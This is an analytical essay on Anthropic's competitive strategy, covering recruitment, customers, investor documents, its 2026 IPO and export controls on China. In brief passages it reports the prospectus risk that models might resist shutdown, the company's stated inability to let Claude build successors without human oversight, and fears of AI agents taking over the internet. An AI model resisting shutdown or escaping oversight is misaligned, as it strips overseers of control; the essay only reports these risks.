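The bluntest version of Anthropic's position is the remark "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin included it in his October list of complaints about the company and dated it to after the White House Accord, but he did not name the speaker or specify whether "second place" meant a company behind its rivals or a country behind China. Talk of winning was common that day. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) reports that Amodei, outside the White House, repeated Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" and added that "we can win safe".

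By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark better but still believed the strategy works best at the frontier. Amodei then contradicted the remark as a claim about companies in his November footnote, where he accepted that a company can influence others without leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concluded that a developer can race to the top from second place or a tie for first. He argued that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" are far from adequate.

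Unlike a company that is only near the front, a company with a lead can pause to work on safety without falling behind. In the Oxford model of an AI race, too, the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. But capabilities in that model are random, so it leaves out the danger Amodei admits, that the leader makes the other teams faster.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique by CA23 (2026) on LessWrong, describes the company's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to do safety research. CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects the company to end up with a lead of less than a month.

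A one-month lead would leave Anthropic little room for caution. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model 30 days before a rival finishes an equally good one. Under its voluntary rule, Anthropic waits 14 days before using the model to help build its successor, so it still starts 16 days ahead of a rival that doesn't wait. If Anthropic alone observed the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants to put into law, it would start 30 days behind. It could wait that long without losing its lead only if its rivals had to wait too.

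## Recruits and customers as a source of pressure

Without a law that makes everyone wait, rivals need another reason to be careful, and Amodei's main answer is the competition for staff. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei writes that many of them joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates tell them this. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

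Amodei names no rival in this account and doesn't specify X. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave an example besides interpretability, OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. He said it had a lot in common with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles. He thought others had seen the advantages of Anthropic's practice and adopted it, but he did not claim that OpenAI had lost recruits over it. He added that Anthropic could borrow ideas from OpenAI's version.

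A rival could confirm the mechanism by disclosing that candidates had turned it down over a particular practice and that it had then adopted that practice. No rival appears to have done so publicly. The timing of adoption might also provide evidence. If recruitment was the cause, the companies that lost the most candidates should have adopted the practices first, and practices that candidates can see should have spread faster than hidden ones. Candidates' own explanations would be imperfect evidence, because Amodei has asked them to cite such practices, and someone who mainly wanted Anthropic's shares may find that a more polite reason to give.

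Even if a rival believes the candidates, it can offer them more money instead of adopting the safeguard they want. Suppose ten researchers turn a company down because it lacks a safeguard, but each would have joined for an extra $1 million a year. The company can win them back for $10 million a year, so recruitment alone gives it no reason to adopt a safeguard that costs more than that. A small interpretability team might cost less, but holding back a major model for a month would almost certainly cost more.

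Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep their best researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from moving to a competitor.

### Where researchers go

The newest figures on researchers' moves come from Zeki Data, a British company. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* and warned that public information may undercount these employees.

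The best-known retention figures are older and come from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm's report that drew on a database of more than 650 million professionals. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), does not include retention rates for individual AI developers. The table combines SignalFire's 2025 rates, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, with Zeki's data.

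| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires for each person who left (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Share of Google DeepMind's leavers who went there over 12 months (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |
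| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not given |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

Anthropic is an attractive employer, but the number of hires per leaver exaggerates its advantage because that number depends on how fast a company is growing. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them, they have the same retention rate. But if one grows by 152%, it has to hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for each leaver, while if the other grows by 27%, it has to hire only 370, or fewer than 4 for each leaver.

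The retention rate avoids this problem, and on that measure Anthropic was only two points ahead of Google DeepMind. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were so small and young. SignalFire's researchers expected some movement to Anthropic simply because it was "the hot new startup", but the scale surprised them.

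Five current and former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures that had little to do with safety: large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to work on Gemini. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. By July, Google DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors to other projects.

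Google DeepMind's publication rules are a counterexample to "almost without fail". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made papers harder to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on some of them. Zeki's researchers think this may have made the company less attractive to scientists. If Google DeepMind responded to departures as Amodei describes, it would have had good reason to relax the rules, but Nolan does not report that it did. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. It may have decided that keeping its methods from competitors was worth losing some staff.

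### The appeal of Anthropic's mission

Jan Leike's move is better evidence that safety matters to some recruits. Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture, and went to Anthropic to lead alignment science, according to genaipod's *All at One Company*. His complaint explains why he left OpenAI, but it does not identify an Anthropic practice that OpenAI could have copied to keep him. Rivals' interpretability teams, as Amodei describes them, remain the main example of a safety investment that followed pressure from recruits.

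Meta's offers of enormous pay packages in 2025 tested researchers' loyalty. Amodei refused to match them because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. He said several of his employees had turned Meta down because it was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which could not be bought. At least two Anthropic engineers reportedly accepted. Sam Altman made a similar claim about OpenAI, saying that none of its best people had gone to Meta, so resistance to such offers may not have been unique to Anthropic.

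The Next Web argues that once every laboratory can pay millions, mission becomes the main difference between employers. It adds that researchers also want computing power, influence over what a company builds, and shares before it goes public. By 2026 Anthropic could offer all of these. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei worried such large financial rewards would make it harder to keep employees who were committed to the mission.

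Anthropic uses a culture interview to try to identify committed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Two former employees said the interview had not always included this question, and posts by applicants suggest it was in use by 2025. One candidate admitted they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Other applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so some may learn to give a better answer. As the shares become more valuable, Anthropic and the rivals it outbids find it harder to know whether a recruit came because of Anthropic's safety practices.

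### What customers pay for

Some safety research directly benefits the customer. A bank, for example, wants a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. A Fortune profile of Amodei connects Anthropic's research on these problems with what businesses want, under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Amodei has similarly said that companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

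But the same bank gains little from a filter that stops strangers from asking about biological weapons, because most of the benefit goes to the public. Business customers may therefore encourage developers to make models more reliable, but not to adopt safeguards like ASL-3.

The investment site inter.capital claims that Anthropic's legal structure and safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check a supplier's governance. It cites survey data in which Claude has 42% to 54% of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Those figures measure how much businesses use Claude for coding, but not why they chose it. A contract, tender or survey in which buyers ranked safety above performance and price would be evidence that safety decided a purchase.

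In the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic said that people try Claude, find it valuable and recommend it at work, and that its use then spreads through the organisation, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two business customers, which many people believe to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If either wanted fewer restrictions, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to listen.

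Customers also seem to respond quickly to model quality. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to unpopular versions of Opus and strong competition from Astra. He expected growth to recover because Opus 5.5 was better. He also mentioned customers' problems with Fable's data retention, but focused mainly on performance.

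Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare case in which a public refusal may have won customers. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, the department complained that the company would not provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic lost government contracts, but Claude then became the most popular app in the US app stores. Axios concluded that the overall effect on revenue was unclear.

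News coverage made this restriction visible to the public, and it did not inconvenience ordinary users. Filters that block a biologist's question are much less likely to win that biologist's business. The episode suggests that consumers may reward a company for taking a stand, but it is little evidence of whether they would wait longer for a new model or accept more refusals.

### Cautious people in frontier jobs

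A reputation for safety can also attract people who would otherwise refuse to build more powerful AI. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, including those who would work on making models more capable. If it succeeds in choosing conscientious people, some of them will speed up the technology that worries them. When it hires people who would otherwise have worked at a university, a government agency or an evaluator such as METR, it also leaves fewer skilled people to check the developers from outside.

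Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew attention to this problem. He had worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In his resignation statement, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic did understand, he said, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

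Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the company was trying its best and that current models did not threaten extinction. He and Coxon disagree more about whether someone who believes in the risk should stay at Anthropic than about how large the risk is.

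Coxon came to Anthropic from OpenAI, so his career isn't evidence that Anthropic draws people into frontier work. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew. He left two months before he would have received any shares, which makes a financial motive for the warning less likely.

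Anthropic's defenders can reply that many of its researchers would otherwise have worked for a less careful company. Leike and Coxon believed they had already done so, and a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. But these people were already at a frontier developer, so their moves don't show what someone who came to Anthropic from a university or a nonprofit would have done instead.

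Suppose that 100 people join Anthropic because of its reputation, and that 60 of them would otherwise have joined a rival frontier company. The other 40 are new to frontier AI companies. Anthropic's defenders have to assume that the benefit of having all 100 at a more careful company outweighs how much those 40 speed up AI development. Critics have to assume that Anthropic could not have hired 40 others who were nearly as good, because with them it would have advanced almost as quickly.

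The argument about replacements also affects Amodei's mechanism. If rivals could easily replace the candidates they lose, they would have little reason to care why those candidates chose Anthropic. The pressure works only if good researchers are scarce, but then each person Anthropic brings into the field speeds up the race more. Anthropic avoids this problem if most of its recruits would have gone to a rival anyway. That is plausible for the candidates Amodei describes, who had turned down other companies. It is least plausible for people who would not consider working for any other developer and so have no rival offer to turn down.

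## What Anthropic has told investors

Developers rely on investors to pay for frontier models, so investors can also reward or punish caution. Anthropic publicly says it works at the frontier because safety research requires it and because it can set a good example. It also has to explain to investors how working at the frontier will make money.

### The pitch deck and the Gulf memo

In 2023, the year Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* and its first RSP, TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch deck with which the company hoped to raise up to $5 billion. In the deck, Anthropic described a planned model much more capable than any then available, and told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 could be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

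This is a different reason for leading from the one in *Core views*. A race to the top needs rivals who stay close enough to copy the leader, but if the leaders pull away for good, the priority is to be one of them. The two reasons are compatible, since someone who expected a few companies to control powerful AI permanently might want at least one of them to be careful. But Anthropic wrote the deck to raise money, and investors like a lead that competitors can't close, so the deck is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would attract investors than of what its founders believed.

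The forecast has not come true so far. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that by autumn 2026 none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had kept the lead for long, and freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best ones.

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported that the company was still unprofitable and that Amodei hoped its size would help him influence the industry. That year Wired published details of a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He had concerns about authoritarian governments but argued that staying at the frontier would be considerably harder without Gulf money. Amodei was writing to employees, some of whom were likely to object, so he had less reason to exaggerate the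 company's prospects than in a pitch to investors. But he was also defending a decision, so he had reason to stress how badly Anthropic needed the capital.

### From early supporters to suppliers and states

Anthropic announced its first funding, $124 million, in 2021. Its early investors included people, such as Dustin Moskovitz, who cared whether the company would advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In 2026 it raised sums hundreds of times larger, mostly from other kinds of investors.

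| Date | Sum | Value of the company | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue, with MGX among the co-leaders |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia; $15 billion from cloud providers |
| November 2026, share offering | $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Institutions and the public |
| November 2026, private placement | $26 billion | – | Suppliers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia |

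GIC is Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. MGX is an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so Anthropic did take Gulf money. When Anthropic announced the February round, it said the investment would pay for frontier research, products and infrastructure. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the money. Amazon supplied $5 billion of the May round, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*.

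A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic can gain from the company's growth through both a higher share price and sales of computing power. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to provide computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude and develop competing models. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

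Some of this financing penalises slow growth. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover certain lease payments by issuing the chip company Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost an extra $400 million a year. An early supporter who cared mainly about safety might have accepted slower growth for the sake of caution, whereas under these terms Anthropic would have to pay for it.

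### The draft prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus in September, two weeks after Amodei called on developers to slow down.

Anthropic stated in the draft that customer use, and therefore revenue, depended on new models. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wang and Soni (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company had released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's essay. Amodei had asked developers to slow the improvement of their models rather than stop releasing them, so the release doesn't prove he broke his word. But it's hard to see how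 a company that depends on frequent releases could slow down much without losing money.

Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spent on safety. It described the work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. It said the returns on its safety investments were unclear, but that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. This is more cautious than Amodei's claim elsewhere that such market-like forces are strong.

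In a separate post that month, Anthropic had reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. A single week may not be typical, and computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort because a team could do valuable work with many researchers and few chips.

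Reuters also pointed out a circular argument in the draft, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls a central paradox. Anthropic told investors that making AI safer required more powerful AI, and that more powerful AI was more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways. The company had publicly argued much the same in 2023. When Reuters reported on the draft, outsiders had only the passages that journalists chose to quote, and Anthropic could still change the document.

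### The public prospectus

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October. The filing listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. The risks included the possibility that Anthropic's models would resist being shut down, and that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

These warnings reveal less than they seem to, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once the regulator has approved a company's disclosures, they limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic therefore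 had reason to mention even dangers it considered remote. Its descriptions of how it makes money are better evidence of its plans, because they had to persuade investors and could expose the company to lawsuits if they were misleading.

Anthropic also told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors without "similar constraints". This is the danger in the two-firm game that a safeguard costs more than it earns. Anthropic had reason to worry about even short delays, because models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak.

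Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This matches Amodei's September essay, though readers who remembered only the headline about slowing down might have expected Anthropic to commit to more.

Anthropic was more direct with investors about using AI to build its successors. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI drive its own improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude already wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

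These figures help to sell the shares, but Anthropic also listed AI-driven research among the risks. It warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In an amended filing in November, it admitted that it had not always noticed right away when its development sped up sharply. UA.News reports that Anthropic also said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was therefore telling investors that its business depended on automating AI research and that it didn't yet know how to fully automate it safely. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

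The accounts show how much of Anthropic's computing goes into that work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split for the first half of 2026:

| Use of computing | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.4 billion |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.6 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.9 billion |
| Total | $8.9 billion |

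If the 6% from the July sample week applied to the whole third category, about $360 million would have gone to safety in six months. This is only a rough estimate, because the category also includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, which easily covered the cost of the computing needed to serve Claude's customers. The reported net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of how the business is doing, because $72.4 billion of it came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was $693 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

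### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in the October filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Journalists who added up the deals reached very different totals.

Reuters' figure of $518 billion came from the September draft and covered six partners. The amounts CNA lists add up to about that total: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The first four come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic could largely cancel the xAI agreements with 90 days' notice.

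By October the agreements with xAI, now part of SpaceX, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, another summary of Fortune's reporting, lists $417 billion of agreed spending and, separately, $125–150 billion of reserved capacity. Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in an amended filing in November, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

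| Total | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | October filing; Wall Street Journal figure cited by The New Republic | Agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of them non-cancelable |
| $518 billion | September draft; Reuters figure in CNA | Expected spending with six partners, including deals that Anthropic could cancel |
| $542–567 billion | October filing; Fortune figure in UA.News | Agreed spending plus reserved capacity |
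| About $800 billion | October filing; sums by Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch | Chip contracts in the first sum; commitments and potential spending on different terms in the second |
| $895.4 billion | November amendment | Anthropic's own total for computing and infrastructure, running to 2045 |

About $70 billion of the final total is due within 12 months. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, so the coming year's payments would slightly exceed revenue if it didn't grow. The payments then increase. Mint puts the commitments at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, an average of roughly $110 billion a year.

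These bills put pressure on Anthropic to keep its sales growing, but they don't directly require it to train stronger models. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it can supply. If it paused a training run, it could use some of the chips to serve them or to do safety research. But customers prefer new models. Pausing alongside rivals would cost Anthropic much less than pausing alone, because customers couldn't switch to a better model.

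### The share offering

OpenAI had also filed for an IPO, but on 12 September Altman said it would not list in 2026 because so much was happening in safety that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". The remark may have been aimed at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

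Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Including the private placement, they raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion from the public offering. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that around half of the institutions that applied for shares received none, and that Anthropic now had about $230 billion in cash. The company indicated that it would probably not need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future.

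Demand on this scale shows that investors will buy shares in a company that describes its dangers over 93 pages, but it doesn't show that they bought them because of the company's caution. In The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said that Anthropic would need to sustain rapid growth while managing enormous costs. Investors had already lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value that autumn, when its growth slowed.

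On the day of the listing, Amodei made a stronger promise than Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus. He said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do, but he set no date or test, so investors can't tell how long a delay he would accept. The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called the company reckless over AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself.

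### A plan to race, or the price of influence

Critics can read these documents as a plan to race. In 2023, Anthropic sought money by telling investors that the leading companies might soon be too far ahead to catch, and three years later it told them it needed frequent releases and AI-driven research to keep up. *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

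Anthropic's defenders can read the same documents as showing what the company must do to have influence. If rivals and officials listen mainly to commercially important companies, Anthropic has to buy computing power and find investors to pay for it. It also told those investors that its precautions might slow it down, which a company concerned only with winning would have less reason to disclose. Defenders can add that Amodei had already said publicly most of what critics found in the prospectus, including that he was unwilling to slow down alone.

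The documents show that Anthropic's business needs a steady supply of better models, even if its leaders want influence only for the sake of safety. This favours the critics' view of how the company is likely to behave, though the documents can't establish what the leaders intend. The defenders' reading is strongest for the years when Anthropic had to keep raising money from investors.

Anthropic has had more freedom to slow down since the listing. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes and public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9%, so investors who want faster growth cannot outvote the founders. The company's cash would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue from customers. Anthropic can therefore afford to postpone training its next model for much longer than the current two months, although it would lose customers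 during a long delay if its rivals carried on.

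## Competition with China as a reason to stay ahead

Investors can no longer outvote Anthropic's founders, but Amodei has his own reason to keep developing AI. In his November essay, he rejected a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He mainly means China, the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies near the frontier of AI.

### From the "entente" to the pacing plan

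Amodei set out an early version of this position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to form an "entente", an alliance that would stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, treats this as a strategy for changing China's politics as well.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. Many people took this as a sign that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the limits mattered more than ever. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China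 might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. That lead might then become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

Anthropic made the same argument to the Trump administration in a 2025 policy submission, saying that the "strategic window for export controls is now". In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic called for strong controls and claimed that its ASL-3 safeguards showed that safety measures did not slow innovation.

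In September 2025 Anthropic applied the policy to its own customers. It already refused to serve companies in China, but some got access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

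A year later, in the third step of his pacing plan, Amodei called for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the use of data centres abroad. Democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In November he restated the plan as safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

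### How a lead is supposed to buy time

These two aims seem to conflict, since one asks China to cooperate and the other tries to hold it back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the fullest explanation of why the company thinks they fit together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use and gain military power from it, so democracies should build it first.
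2. If American and Chinese developers are neck and neck, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A lead relieves this pressure.
3. A lead also gives the United States more leverage in talks with China about safety.
4. Computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and China cannot make enough advanced chips. Export controls can therefore preserve the lead.
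5. American developers can then slow down without falling behind, as long as the controls also hold Chinese developers back.

The first premise is partly a judgment about governments. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objected that Amodei was handing more power to the American military under a president the magazine considers dangerous. Anthropic has doubts about the US government too, which it showed by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic could still think Chinese control would be worse.

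The other premises are largely empirical. The second is consistent with the Oxford model of an AI race, but how much caution a lead allows depends on its size. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would roughly cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. A lead of a few months would be too short. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

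Suppose American developers are four months ahead and a new safety rule adds two months to the development of each model. If Chinese developers keep their current pace, the lead disappears after two generations of models. A 24-month lead would last twelve generations.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The newsletter article *America First* asks whether, for reasons like this, the United States could pace AI development alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also sees value in starting with domestic rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known safety bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, mostly require modest steps, such as publishing documents about how a model should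 behave. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes would delay developers much more.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. But he expected his measures against China to widen the American lead over three to five years, according to Sputnik International's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Any pause in the next year would therefore have to rely on American developers' existing lead or on an agreement with China.

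### The size of the lead and the role of chips

In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. For the autumn, Yeni Şafak estimated a gap of about four months for freely downloadable models. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) noted that by some measures Chinese models were as capable as American ones.

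These estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Some downloadable models are not Chinese, and Anthropic believes that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models to themselves. But in all the estimates, the gap is well below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

Chinese executives have said limited access to advanced chips holds them back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips." He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

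Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees, and told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Huang has an interest in this view because he wants to sell chips to China, but the small gap between American and Chinese models seems to support him.

Anthropic replies that Chinese developers have kept up by getting around export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Distillation gives Chinese developers another way to catch up.

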